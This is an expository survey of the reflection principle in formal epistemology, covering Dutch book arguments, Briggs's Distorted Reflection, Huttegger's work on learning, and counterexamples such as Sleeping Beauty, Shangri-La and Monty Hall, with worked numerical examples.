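Suppose she will toss the coin twice and see both results. She knows that her credence in "biased" will end at 0.390 if and only if she gets a head then a tail, or a tail then a head. Each sequence has probability 0.205, and her credence in "biased" is 0.390 given either one, so it is also 0.390 given that one or the other occurs. Her credence now, on the supposition that it will end at 0.390, should therefore be 0.390.

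In general, R amounts to "one of the items Ei for which P(A | Ei) = r is true". Adding up over those items,

P(A | R) = [sum of P(A | Ei) × P(Ei)] / [sum of P(Ei)] = r,

because every P(A | Ei) in the top line is r.

An agent who is certain that she will condition on her evidence knows which later credence each piece of evidence would lead to. The halfway agent lacks this certainty, so she can end at 0.558 on evidence that supports 0.615.

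Because she is certain that she will learn only truths, the supposition that she will end at 0.390 implies that she will get one head and one tail. If she thought she might misread a toss, it would imply only that she will believe she got one of each, which is weaker evidence about the coin.

An agent who knows her present credences can work out which evidence would lead to which later credence. Suppose her credence in "biased" given heads is 0.615, but she suspects that it is 0.6. If she supposes that her credence in "biased" will be 0.6 after one toss, she infers that the coin will land heads. Her credence in "biased" on that supposition is therefore 0.615, not 0.6.

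The agent must be certain that these conditions hold. Van Fraassen argued in 1995 that anyone who conditions must satisfy reflection, and Jonathan Weisberg replied in 2007 that the argument works only for an agent who is sure that she will condition and that she will know her own later credences. An agent who will always condition but doubts that she will can violate the principle.

### A bet on a horse race

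Van Fraassen's 1984 argument was meant for all rational agents, including those who doubt their own future credences. Let H be the proposition that a certain horse will win, and let E be the proposition that tomorrow the agent's credence in H will be 1/3. Suppose that today her credence is 0.4 in E and 0.3 in "E and not H". Her credence in "E and H" is then 0.1, so her credence in H given E is 1/4, whereas reflection requires it to be 1/3.

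A bettor sells her three tickets today at prices she considers fair.

| Ticket | Payoff | Price |
|---|---|---|
| On "E, and the horse loses" | $1 | $0.30 |
| On "not E" | $3/4 | $0.45 |
| On E | $1/12 | $1/30 |

She has paid 3/4 plus 1/30. If E is false, she collects 3/4. If E is true, she collects 1/12, and her credence that the horse will lose is now 2/3. The bettor offers her 2/3 for the ticket that pays $1 if the horse loses, and she sells. Since 2/3 + 1/12 = 3/4, she gets back 3/4 in either case and loses 1/30, about three cents. This is the betting strategy that Lewis and Teller used to defend conditioning, except that E is now a proposition about the agent's own credence.

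Whether the loss shows that her present credences are faulty depends on how she came by them. Suppose she may hear one of two reports about the horse before tomorrow, each with probability 0.2. The groom may report a slow gallop, which she now thinks would support a credence of 1/3 in H, or the vet may report a sore leg, which would support 1/6. If she hears neither, 1/2 would be right. She is fond of the horse, though, and expects that she will not be able to lower her credence below 1/3 whatever the vet says. Conditional on her ending at 1/3, the two reports are therefore equally likely, so her present conditional credence in H is the average of 1/3 and 1/6, which is 1/4.

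These are van Fraassen's numbers. There is nothing wrong with her present credence of 1/4. She could avoid losing to the bettor by raising it to 1/3, but that would treat her own fondness for the horse as evidence about its leg. The bettor profits from a mistake she expects to make tomorrow, but his bets don't show that she should ignore that prospect now.

### Credence as commitment

Van Fraassen knew that the principle looked wrong for people who expect to be drugged or to forget things. He defended it with a view he called voluntarism, on which a person who states a credence takes on a commitment, much as she does when she makes a promise, and does not just describe her state of mind. Someone who promises to repay a loan and adds that she is as likely as not to default undermines her promise, even if both statements are sincere. Van Fraassen thought that someone who states an opinion while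 disowning the opinions she will reach later undermines herself in a similar way.

Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock examined this defense in 1994 and argued that reflection makes sense even if statements of credence are only descriptions, and that voluntarism is not especially well suited to explaining it. Their example is a character called Rational Joe, who sometimes misjudges how strongly his evidence supports a hypothesis but corrects every error he notices. He doesn't expect his remaining errors to make his later credences too high or too low on average, so he satisfies reflection.

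Briggs objects that this describes Joe but gives nobody else a reason to copy him. The horse lover knows the direction in which she tends to err. She can promise to take the vet seriously, but if she expects to break the promise, voluntarism explains only why admitting this is awkward for her, and doesn't make the admission false.

In a later defense, *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995), van Fraassen gave up arguing from bets, which he thought rested on an oversimplified model of decisions. He described a weather forecaster who at 6 p.m. announces a 50% chance of rain and at 8 a.m. updates the figure according to a written manual. Someone studies the manual and finds that the morning figure will be below 20% whatever data come in overnight. The problem is clear without any bets, because people who must decide in the evening use his forecast as the best available estimate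 of the morning one, and his own procedures guarantee that it is too high.

The forecaster's record would also suffer, whatever the weather. Suppose he announces "rain" when his probability is above 2/3 and "some chance of rain" when it is between 1/3 and 2/3. Take 100 days on which his manual led him from "rain" in the evening to "some chance of rain" in the morning. If it rained on more than two thirds of those days, his morning probabilities were too low, and if it rained on fewer, his evening probabilities were too high.

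A similar argument covers people who have only all-or-nothing beliefs. Suppose a man believes that the winter will be either wet or dry, and his rules for changing his mind will lead him to rule out a dry winter within a month, whatever he observes. If the winter turns out to be dry, he is certain to replace a true belief with a false one, which van Fraassen calls a design flaw.

He draws the General Reflection Principle from such cases. It requires a person's present opinion to lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may come to hold. Because the principle needs only a range, it also applies to people whose opinions are too vague to express as a single number.

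The forecaster is a persuasive example because he wrote the manual and stands behind both forecasts, whereas the horse lover doesn't endorse the effect her fondness will have on her beliefs. The range requirement is also much weaker than reflection. The horse lover satisfies it because her present credence in H is 0.4, which lies between the 1/3 and 1/2 she expects to end at. But her expected later credence is 0.433 rather than 0.4, so she violates even the weaker form of the 1984 principle.

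According to an abstract on PhilArchive, van Fraassen argued in 1999 that conditioning is the correct procedure only in special circumstances, which are found in scientific experiments but far from everywhere. He related this argument to reflection.

### Incoherence and self-doubt

Many philosophers concluded that if the betting argument for reflection fails, so does the betting argument for conditioning. Briggs tries to separate the two arguments by distinguishing incoherence from self-doubt.

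Someone who believes both that it is raining and that it is not raining is incoherent, because her beliefs can't both be true. But someone can believe without contradiction *that she has* those two beliefs. It may be true that she has them, and she may have good evidence for it, although she must be wrong about either her own beliefs or the weather. Briggs calls an agent self-doubting if she suspects that her own beliefs are incoherent.

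Self-doubt can lead to a sure loss even when all the bets take place on one day. Suppose A and B can't both be true, and an agent's credence in "A or B" equals the sum of her credences in each. But she has a credence of 0.2 that it exceeds that sum by 0.1. She will pay two cents for a ticket that returns ten cents if her suspicion is right. The bettor adds further bets that take effect only if it is right, and she would then lose ten cents on them because her credences would be inconsistent. She therefore loses two cents either way, although her credences are in fact consistent.

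Briggs proposes telling the two defects apart by asking what the bets an agent actually makes would have paid in other possible circumstances, including ones in which her credences were different. If the bets lose in all of them, she is incoherent. If the horse lover's credence in H tomorrow is not 1/3, she holds her three tickets and makes no further trade. If her credence had been 1/3 and the horse had lost, the same tickets would have paid $1.08, more than the $0.78 she spent. The tickets don't lose in every circumstance, so she is only self-doubting.

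For the bets against someone who fails to condition, Briggs considers only circumstances in which whatever she learned is true. The bets lose in all of them, so failing to condition counts as incoherence. Anna Mahtani objected in 2012 that this restriction causes trouble in other cases. Suppose the horse lover will learn for certain tomorrow whether her credence in H is 1/3. The test must now leave out the circumstances that kept her from counting as incoherent, so she counts as incoherent. But her doubts about her reaction to the vet are as reasonable as before, since her extra self-knowledge tomorrow has no bearing on them.

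An agent who violates reflection suspects that she will fail to condition on true evidence, and she may be right. Briggs's corrected version, Qualified Reflection, therefore requires an agent to satisfy reflection only if she is certain that she will condition on true evidence.

Since hardly anyone is certain of that, Briggs adds a formula for everyone else, called Distorted Reflection:

P(A | later credence in A is r) = r − D.

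D is the amount by which the agent, judging by her present credences, expects r to exceed the credence that her evidence will support. For the horse lover, r is 1/3. There is a 1/2 chance that she will have heard the groom, and then 1/3 will be the right credence. There is a 1/2 chance that she will have heard the vet, and then 1/3 will be too high by 1/6. D is therefore 1/12, and her present credence in H, on the supposition that her later credence will be 1/3, should be 1/3 − 1/12 = 1/4.

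D is zero for an agent who is certain she will condition on true evidence. It is also zero for Rational Joe, whose expected errors cancel. Briggs regards Joe's agreement with reflection as a lucky coincidence, because it comes from his ignorance of how he will go wrong and not from confidence in his later judgment.

The formula follows from the axioms of probability, so it adds nothing to what an agent's credences already imply. Like Bayes' theorem, it helps her work out credences that are hard to judge directly. She may have no immediate idea what to think on the supposition that her future credence will be 1/3, but have a fair idea of which reports would lead her to that credence and how much she would overrate the horse after each. If she is nearly certain that she will condition properly, D is close to zero and reflection is a good approximation.

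### What the bettor has to know

Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, finds a different gap in van Fraassen's argument. The bettor has to buy back a ticket if and only if the agent's credence in H is 1/3 tomorrow, so he must be able to tell what it is without error. Suppose it is 1/3 but he thinks it isn't, and doesn't buy back the ticket. If the horse then loses, the agent still has her ticket and finishes $0.30 ahead.

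Van Fraassen could reply that she will surely know her own credence, and that it is only fair to let the bettor know what she knows. Rescorla denies that she will surely know it. People are poor judges of how confident they are. For example, a defense lawyer who privately thinks his client is guilty may convince himself that he doesn't think so.

An agent who can make such mistakes can violate reflection even if she conditions on everything she becomes certain of. Suppose that tomorrow she becomes certain that her credence in H is 1/3. Conditioning on this makes her credence 1/4, so she is certain of something false. The bettor makes the same mistake and offers her 2/3 for her ticket, but she now values it at 3/4 and refuses. Rescorla proves that no betting strategy guarantees a loss against an agent whose credences obey the axioms and who conditions on whatever she becomes certain of, true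 or false, whether or not she satisfies reflection. Agents with other updating rules can be made to lose for certain, using the buy-back bets with which he repaired the argument for conditioning.

This protection is weaker than it sounds. Suppose she will become certain of either E or "not E" and condition on it. Her credence in H will then be 1/4 or 1/2. Neither is 1/3, so E is false, her tickets return 3/4, and she loses the 1/30. Rescorla replies that a loss counts as guaranteed only if the agent herself can see no way to avoid it. Someone who doesn't know that Hesperus and Phosphorus are both names for Venus, and bets that they are different, can't win, but she isn't irrational. Similarly, the horse lover has a credence of 0.4 in E, so from her point of view she may still make a profit.

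But if she were certain that she would condition, and knew her own conditional credences, she could not have a credence of 0.4 in E, because she would know that her later credence would be either 1/4 or 1/2. The outcomes that save her from a sure loss are possible for her only because she doubts her own updating or her knowledge of her own credences. Rescorla's and Briggs's analyses therefore reach much the same conclusion, that an agent who conditions can violate reflection, but not if she is completely confident that she will condition and will know her own credences.

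Rescorla accepts that the betting argument may work against an agent who thinks she can't be mistaken about her own credences. He doesn't find this troubling, since no human being is in that position.

### Reflection as a mark of learning

Brian Skyrms, in work published in 1990, and later Simon Huttegger used the principle for a different purpose, to distinguish learning from other causes of changed beliefs, such as a blow to the head. It is most useful when the agent can't say what she learned, as with the glimpse of a jelly bean that raised her credence in "green" from 0.5 to 0.8. Skyrms calls such a case black-box learning. The black box is the process that turns the old credences into the new ones, which neither the agent nor an observer may understand.

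If the agent can think about her own credences, the proposition "my new credence in green is 0.8" can take the place of the missing evidence. Reflection requires her credence in green, given this proposition, to be 0.8. If it is, her change of mind has the form of conditioning on that proposition.

According to Huttegger's *Superconditioning* (2024), an agent should expect any real learning experience to make her more accurate and improve her decisions, and it should not expose her to a sure loss. Each of these three conditions supports reflection. *Generalized Learning and Conditional Expectation* (2022) extends the arguments about decisions and sure loss to general probability theory, which covers continuous quantities.

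The horse lover illustrates all three. The bettor can take 1/30 from her. Judged by her current credences, she would be more accurate tomorrow if she replaced any credence of 1/3 with 1/4. She would also pay to settle some bets on the horse today, for the same reason that an agent who plans not to condition would pay to avoid free evidence.

On this approach, her violation of reflection shows that, in her own view, she will not simply learn something before tomorrow. It is no reason to criticize her present credences. The counterexamples to the 1984 principle are also much weaker, since someone who expects a drug to change her mind does not regard the change as learning. But reflection can no longer settle what she should believe in such cases, because it applies only once she has decided that she will be learning.

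### When a change of mind could be conditioning

The stand-in propositions describe how learning changes the agent's credences, not what she learned. In *Superconditioning*, Huttegger asks whether there could in principle be an ordinary proposition that would explain the change, even if the agent has no concept for it.

In 1982, Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell showed when a single change in an agent's credences could have come from conditioning. If the number of possibilities is finite, conditioning on some proposition in a richer set of possibilities would produce the change, as long as the agent doesn't give positive credence to anything she previously gave zero. Almost any change of mind meets this condition, even a jump from 0.01 to 0.99 for no reason.

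Huttegger considers all the credences the agent might move to, which makes the test harder to pass. He proves that a change from a prior to one of several possible posteriors can be represented as conditioning on a partition if and only if the prior is a weighted average of the posteriors, with the same weights for every proposition.

One direction is the familiar proof that the expected posterior equals the prior. For the other, he constructs the richer list. Suppose a glimpse of the bean will take the agent's credence in "green" from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.3. The weights must be 0.4 and 0.6, since 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5. We then pair each color with each of two labels, "bright" and "dull", and multiply each possible later credence by its weight.

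| Possibility | Credence |
|---|---|
| Green, bright | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 |
| Not green, bright | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 |
| Green, dull | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 |
| Not green, dull | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 |

The credences for "green" add up to 0.5, as they should. Conditioning on "bright" gives 0.32/0.40, or 0.8, and conditioning on "dull" gives 0.18/0.60, or 0.3. The same construction works for any number of possibilities and posteriors. If her credence after the glimpse could only be 0.6 or 0.8, no weighted average of the two would equal 0.5, so no proposition could account for the change.

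The weights must also fit her other credences. In the bag where half the green beans are mint, Jeffrey's rule would take her credence in "mint" from 0.25 to 0.4 after the bright glimpse, or to 0.15 after the other. The weighted average, 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.15, equals her prior credence of 0.25, so the whole change could come from conditioning. If the bright glimpse instead took "mint" to 0.6, the average would be 0.33, and the change could not come from conditioning.

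David Lewis thought that an ideal agent would always condition, and that Jeffrey's rule was for less perfect agents who might mistake their evidence. By Huttegger's theorem, a user of Jeffrey's rule whose possible posteriors average to her prior has an ideal counterpart who conditions and ends up with the same credences. Skyrms suggested that a machine whose credences don't seem to change by conditioning may be conditioning at a deeper level, in terms that its engineer can't see. By the same theorem, this is possible only if its possible posteriors average to its prior.

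The theorem does not require the agent to have credences about her future credences. If she does, and each possible posterior assigns probability 1 to her holding that posterior, then the weights equal her present credences in ending up with each posterior, and van Fraassen's original principle follows.

Passing the test doesn't prove that she has learned anything. Huttegger gives the example of someone with two possible later states of mind, in each of which she is 90% confident that she is in the other. It is easy to find a prior that averages the two, so the theorem doesn't rule out that the change came from conditioning. But in either state she will be badly wrong about herself. Huttegger therefore treats the averaging condition as necessary but not sufficient for learning.

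The theorem extends to credences at two different times. Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson and Sarah Moss, hold that a person's credences should depend on her present evidence and an underlying prior, not on the credences she held yesterday. Huttegger shows that even this view constrains how credences change over time. Suppose that her credence in A could be 0.2 or 0.6 on Monday, and 0.7 or 0.9 on Tuesday. Her credences on the two days can't all come from one prior by conditioning, because that prior would have to lie both between 0.2 and 0.6 and between 0.7 and 0.9. Whichever credences she had, she would be willing to sell a $1 bet on A for $0.65 on Monday and buy it back for $0.68 on Tuesday, losing $0.03. If her possible credences on Tuesday were instead 0.5 and 0.9, a prior of 0.55 would work, and nobody could be sure of getting her to make such a losing trade.

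### Deferring to the better-placed self

Spohn returned to the principle in 2023 to deal with the changes that van Fraassen's version doesn't cover. He proposed a second principle, which concerns an agent's earlier credences instead of her later ones. If she has forgotten things, her present credence in A, given that her earlier credence in A was r, should be r.

His general principle combines the two. An agent should defer to whichever credences she takes to be superior, her present ones or those she holds at some other time. For example, today she is sure that her dentist appointment is on Tuesday. On the supposition that tomorrow she will be confused and think it is on Wednesday, she should still be sure it is on Tuesday. Once she is confused, she should be sure it is on Tuesday on the supposition that she was sure of this yesterday.

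The backward principle also has an averaging rule. If she has forgotten the day of her appointment, and thinks there is a 70% chance that yesterday she was sure it was Tuesday and a 30% chance that she was sure it was Wednesday, her credence in Tuesday should now be 0.7. So she can't consistently guess that the appointment is on Wednesday while thinking that she was probably sure of Tuesday.

Spohn leaves it to the agent to judge which of her credences are superior. He argues that she must regard every change as either an improvement or a deterioration, because a change that was neither would seem arbitrary to her, and she could not be indifferent to an arbitrary change in her beliefs. The principle therefore covers every change taken singly. But because it relies on her own judgment, it gives her little help with hard cases, such as a hunch or a religious experience, where the disagreement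 is about whether the change was an improvement.

Changes that mix learning with error are even harder to handle. Suppose she first forgets some of what she knows and then learns something new. Her original self can't simply defer to the resulting beliefs, but would be foolish to ignore them. Spohn suggests that she would have to work out what she would have believed if she had learned the new thing without forgetting anything, and he leaves the general problem open.

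Briggs's formula does this calculation for one change of mind. The horse lover will learn something from the vet but misjudge what she learns. If she ignored the supposition that she will end at 1/3, her credence in the horse would stay at 0.4, and if she deferred to her later self, it would be 1/3. The right answer is 1/4, lower than both, because ending at 1/3 is a sign that she will have received bad news and not taken it seriously enough.

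## Where the reflection principle fails

The horse lover violates reflection because she expects to mishandle bad news. Philosophers have described many other people who can foresee a change in their credences and are right not to make it in advance. Some will reason badly or forget something. In the other cases, the problem is either the principle itself or a mistaken description of what the person might learn.

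### Drugs and persuasion

Christensen's 1991 example is a drug called LSQ, which makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If an agent is sure that she will take it tonight, reflection requires her to be 99% confident now that she will be able to fly. Briggs shows that the drug could break either of two conditions for reflection, depending on how it works. If it makes her overrate her evidence, she will not be conditioning. If it makes her hallucinate good evidence that she can fly, she will be conditioning on something false. In the simplest version, nothing she could really observe would support a credence of 0.99. The correction D is then 0.99 minus her present credence, so supposing that she will end up with a credence of 0.99 leaves her present credence unchanged.

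The answer changes if real evidence is possible. Briggs imagines God descending from the clouds and announcing that the agent can fly, which would justify a credence of 0.99. Suppose the agent gives this announcement a probability of 1 in 1,000, and her credence that she can fly without it is 0.001. She also has a 1 in 10 chance of taking a drug that would make her believe the announcement had happened. Conditional on ending at 0.99, her credence that she can fly should be only about 0.011, because the drug is a far more likely cause than a real announcement. If the drug were as improbable as the announcement, this conditional credence should be about 0.5.

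Patrick Maher gives an example with the same structure that doesn't involve drugs. An agent is 90% sure that her friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed, and he is so eloquent that she will become certain of whatever he tells her. She will end up certain of heads only if he says "heads". In that case there is a 90% chance that he knew and a 5% chance that he guessed correctly, so her current credence in heads, conditional on later being certain of it, should be 0.95, not the 1 that the reflection principle requires.

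Briggs thinks reflection gives the right advice in a supposed counterexample from Luc Bovens. A scientist at a small-town university believes she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She also knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Their record is already evidence of a kind, so she should lose confidence even before any contrary test results arrive, odd as that seems. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that proper tests will take her credence to 0.01 and a 10% chance that they will take it to 0.95, her credence should now be 0.104. She can stand by her hypothesis only if she expects the tests to mislead her or expects to misread them.

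### Lost memories

In William Talbott's example, someone is eating spaghetti for dinner. She knows that in a year she will have forgotten this meal but will remember that she eats spaghetti one night in ten, so her credence that she ate it tonight will be 0.1. The reflection principle would require her to have that credence now, while she is eating the spaghetti.

An agent who forgets something is not updating by conditioning. Conditioning on evidence to which she gives positive credence leaves her certainties at 1, so no sequence of such updates can lower her credence from 1 to 0.1. But if she will have forgotten the fact by next year, 0.1 can be a sensible credence for her to have then. She is not at fault now or later, and the reflection principle fails because it relies on the false assumption that a person's evidence only grows.

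Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, lists lost evidence among several standing complaints about conditioning and examines a proposed replacement that uses an "ur-prior". On one version of the proposal, an ur-prior represents how strongly any body of evidence would support each hypothesis, and an agent's credences should always match the ur-prior's credences conditional on all the evidence she has at the time. If she never loses evidence, this gives the same results as ordinary conditioning. If she forgets what she had for dinner, it gives a credence of 0.1.

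Frank Arntzenius described a case in 2003 in which monks escort a traveler to the city of Shangri-La. A fair coin decides whether they go through the mountains (heads) or by sea (tails). If they go by sea, the monks replace her memories of the sea with memories of the mountains when she arrives. The traveler knows all this. Suppose the coin lands heads, so she walks through the mountains, certain of where she is, and nobody alters her memory. Arntzenius holds that her credence in having come through the mountains should still drop to 1/2 on arrival, because she would have the same memories if she had come by sea. She can foresee this drop while she is in the mountains, so reflection would require her credence that she is there to be 1/2 already.

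Briggs treats this as a variant of the forgotten dinner, since the traveler will no longer trust memories she will still have. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz holds that a traveler who came through the mountains should remain confident that she did. He also shows that the most accurate plan depends on when she makes it. Let x be the credence in "mountains" that she plans to have on arrival, which must be the same for both routes because her evidence will be the same. Before the coin toss, her expected inaccuracy by the Brier score is 0.5 × (1 − x)^2 + 0.5 × x^2, which is smallest at x = 1/2. Once she is on the mountain path, it is (1 − x)^2, which is smallest at x = 1. She therefore knows in advance that she will regret her plan as soon as she sets out.

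The right answer depends on whether a belief can stay justified after the agent has lost what justified it. If her credences must fit the evidence she has on arrival, she should move to 1/2, because she lost evidence by leaving the mountain path, just as she would by forgetting. If a well-formed belief can persist, she should stay certain. A second post, *What if I went by the Sea?*, considers the traveler who took the other route. Her case depends on what the monks replace. If they replace only her evidence, and beliefs can persist without it, she might arrive with vivid memories of the mountains and still be sure that she came by sea. That is hard to accept, and it counts in favor of Arntzenius's answer.

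### Sleeping Beauty

*Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) describes a case in which an agent's credence changes although she has neither forgotten anything nor learned anything about the world. On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep. They wake her on Monday, and if a fair coin lands tails they wake her again on Tuesday. After each waking, they give her a drug that makes her forget it. The problem is what her credence in heads should be when she first wakes, not knowing what day it is.

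One answer is 1/2, because the coin is fair and she always knew she would wake up. The other is 1/3, because if the researchers ran the experiment many times, about a third of the wakings would follow heads.

Elga argues that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3. She could be in one of three situations: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to think Monday more probable than Tuesday, so the two tails situations must have equal credence. The researchers could also wait until Monday night to toss the coin, since they need the result only to decide what to do on Tuesday. If Beauty learned that it was Monday, her credence in heads should therefore be 1/2, as it would be for any fair coin not yet tossed. This means heads and Monday must have the same credence as tails and Monday, so each of the three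 situations has a credence of 1/3.

On Sunday, Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2, and she is certain that on Monday it will be 1/3. Elga calls this a new kind of counterexample to reflection because she will have suffered no cognitive mishap by then, since the researchers give her the drug only after the first waking. Her credence changes because the day has become relevant to whether the coin landed heads. When she wakes, her credence in heads is 1/2 if it is Monday and 0 if it is Tuesday, and she gives Monday a credence of 2/3, so the weighted average is 1/3.

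David Lewis argued in 2001 that Sleeping Beauty should have a credence of 1/2 in heads when she wakes, which preserves reflection between Sunday and the first waking. But the conflict returns if the researchers then tell her that it is Monday. On Lewis's view, she wakes with a credence of 1/4 in tails and Monday and 1/4 in tails and Tuesday. Ruling out Tuesday leaves 1/2 for heads against 1/4 for tails, so her credence in heads rises to 2/3, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet. If the researchers had promised on Sunday to tell her, she would have foreseen this rise.

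On a third view, her credence in heads stays at 1/2 both before and after she learns the day. This satisfies reflection throughout but violates ordinary conditioning, because she rules out a situation in which the coin landed tails without becoming more confident of heads.

Bets don't settle the dispute either. Suppose a bettor offers Beauty a ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands heads. If he offers it at every waking, the price at which she breaks even on average is 1/3, since she buys it twice if the coin lands tails. If he offers it once per experiment, the break-even price is 1/2. Now suppose Beauty answers 1/3 on waking but would pay $0.50 for the ticket on Sunday. The bettor could sell it to her then and buy it back on Monday for $0.33, but this guarantees her a loss only if he knows that it is Monday, which she doesn't know. If he must treat every waking alike, he also buys a ticket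 from her on Tuesday if the coin lands tails, and she gains $0.16.

The proof that the expected posterior equals the prior assumes that the agent will learn a proposition whose truth doesn't change over time. "Today is Monday" is true on one day and false on the next, and if the coin lands tails, Beauty wakes in two different situations. The principle was not designed for such beliefs, so its failure here doesn't show that she is irrational. *Person moments make sense of anthropics*, a post on LessWrong, disagrees with Elga about how far the problem extends. It argues that conditioning can handle Sleeping Beauty, Shangri-La and three similar puzzles from Arntzenius without any new rule. If that is right, the problem lies in how philosophers usually model the evidence.

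### Monty Hall

The reflection principle can also appear to fail when an agent is certain what time it is but has a wrong model of the evidence. In the Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat and offers to let her switch to the remaining door.

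Suppose the contestant picks door 1 and the host opens door 3. Many people reason that the car is not behind door 3 and that doors 1 and 2 were equally probable to begin with, so each now has a probability of 1/2. This correctly conditions on "the car is not behind door 3". But the same reasoning would have given door 1 a probability of 1/2 if the host had opened door 2, so the contestant would know in advance that her credence in door 1 would rise from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever door he opened.

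No correct update can do that, so she must have made a mistake before she did any arithmetic. The propositions "the car is not behind door 2" and "the car is not behind door 3" are not an evidence partition, because both are true if the car is behind door 1. Each has probability 2/3, and the two sum to 4/3 because the door 1 case is counted twice.

What she learns is that the host opened door 3. "He opens door 2" and "he opens door 3" do form a partition. If the car is behind door 1, he can open either, and suppose he chooses at random. The probability that he opens door 3 is then 1/2 if the car is behind door 1, 1 if it is behind door 2, and 0 if it is behind door 3. By Bayes' theorem,

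P(door 1 | he opens door 3) = (1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1) = 1/3.

Her credence in door 1 stays at 1/3, and she should switch, because door 2 now has a credence of 2/3.

A posterior of 1/2 is possible, but some other outcome has to compensate for it. The table shows three hosts who behave differently.

| Host | What the contestant may see | Probability | Credence in door 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
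| Avoids the car, otherwise chooses at random | Door 2 opened | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| | Door 3 opened | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Avoids the car, opens door 3 whenever he can | Door 2 opened | 1/3 | 0 |
| | Door 3 opened | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Doesn't know where the car is | A goat | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| | The car | 1/3 | 0 |

The average is 1/3 for every host. Someone who answers 1/2 may be thinking of the host in the bottom rows, who could have revealed the car by accident.

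The check is useful because it can be applied without knowing where the reasoning went wrong. No weighted average of 1/2 and 1/2 equals 1/3, so by Huttegger's theorem these posteriors can't come from conditioning on any partition. But a model can pass the check and still be wrong. If the host always opens door 3 when he can and the contestant thinks he chooses at random, her expected posterior is 1/3 by her own probabilities, although the correct credence after he opens door 3 is 1/2.

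### When the agent can't tell what her evidence is

The contestant can describe what she learned once somebody points out her mistake. Some philosophers think people often can't do this. For example, a person who is awake may be able to tell that she is awake, whereas a dreamer usually can't tell that she is dreaming. Gallow's *Updating for Externalists* describes internalists as holding that an agent's evidence always includes the fact that it is her total evidence, and externalists as denying this.

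Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, use the case of an agent whose credence that a coin will land heads is 0.5. If it lands heads, she will learn this. If it lands tails, she will learn nothing and stay at 0.5, without being able to tell that she has learned nothing. Her credence can rise but can't fall, so its expected later value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Bernhard Salow has argued that an externalist who updates by conditioning could exploit such situations to delude herself, by designing experiments guaranteed to raise her credence in whatever she likes.

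Reflection fails here for the same reason as in Monty Hall, because the two things the agent might learn, "heads" and "heads or tails", overlap. The remedy is also the same. In *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, Schoenfield proves that the plan with the highest expected accuracy, by the agent's present credences, is to condition on the proposition that she learned E, not on E itself. The agent learns nothing only if the coin lands tails, so if she learns nothing, she should be certain of tails. Her possible later credences in heads are therefore 1 and 0, and their average is 0.5.

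This plan is the most accurate one if she can carry it out, but that would require her to respond differently when she has learned nothing, and she can't detect when that has happened. Schoenfield also argues that much of the accuracy-based approach is committed to principles that externalists reject, such as the principle that anyone who knows something knows that she knows it.

Schwarz discusses a related example, a clock whose hand the agent can't read precisely. Suppose the hand points to one of twelve unmarked positions and she can only exclude positions more than one step away. If it points to 3, her evidence is "2, 3 or 4". Conditioning gives each of these 1/3, so her credence in "odd" is 1/3. If it points to 2, her evidence is "1, 2 or 3" and her credence in "odd" is 2/3. In general, her credence in "odd" is 1/3 when the hand is at an odd number and 2/3 when it is at an even number.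 The average is still 1/2, so the weak form of reflection holds for this proposition. The strict form fails, because if her credence in "odd" will be 2/3, the hand is certainly at an even number.

Schoenfield's rule would make her certain that the hand is at 3, because her evidence would be "2, 3 or 4" only if the hand were there. Schwarz, following a suggestion of Gallow's, grants that this would be the best rule for someone whose mind was perfectly sensitive to her evidence. An ordinary observer's mind isn't, so if she came to believe that the hand was exactly at 3, she could easily have done so with the hand at 2 or 4.

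Suppose that when the hand is at 3 she is equally likely to react as if it were at 2, 3 or 4, and likewise for the other positions. Whenever she has the "3" reaction, the hand is equally likely to be at 2, 3 or 4, so the most accurate credence in "odd" is 1/3. Conditioning on "2, 3 or 4" gave her the same credence, but now the hand is at an odd number on a third of the occasions when she has it, so reflection holds again. Her reactions, unlike her evidence, form a partition. *Updating without evidence* (2023), by Yoaav Isaacs and Jeffrey Sanford Russell, studies this kind of planning. Its abstract on PhilArchive gives the example of someone who plans to be fully confident in all truths and will probably end up fully confident in some falsehoods by mistake.

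Externalists disagree about what to give up. Gallow replaces conditioning with a different rule. Others keep conditioning and deny that an agent must always carry out the plan that looked best beforehand. According to a 2018 talk abstract from the Jowett Society, a philosophy society at Oxford, an updating plan is safe from bets that guarantee a loss if and only if it is transparent, meaning the agent is certain what evidence she has, and reflective, meaning she can't set up an inquiry that is bound to raise her credence in a chosen proposition. If externalism is true, conditioning sometimes violates one or both conditions, which exposes the agent to such bets.

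### Can rational beliefs move predictably?

Kevin Dorst accepts that a rational agent may foresee which way her own beliefs will move. In work published in 2023, he argued that this could help explain why people with opposing views drift further apart. One of his examples is a word puzzle in which a string of letters with gaps, such as P_A_ET, can be completed to make a word if a coin landed heads, but not if it landed tails. A person who finds "planet" knows that the coin landed heads. A person who finds nothing has weaker and less clear evidence, because she can't tell how likely she would have been to find a word that was there.

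Suppose she would find half of the words that exist. She then has a 0.25 chance of finding a word, which would make her certain of heads. Conditioning on failure would lower her credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3, so her average credence over both outcomes would be 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 1/2. If she is unsure what to make of her failure and lowers her credence only to 0.4, the average is 0.55. For someone to whom a word would indicate tails, the average credence in heads would be 0.45.

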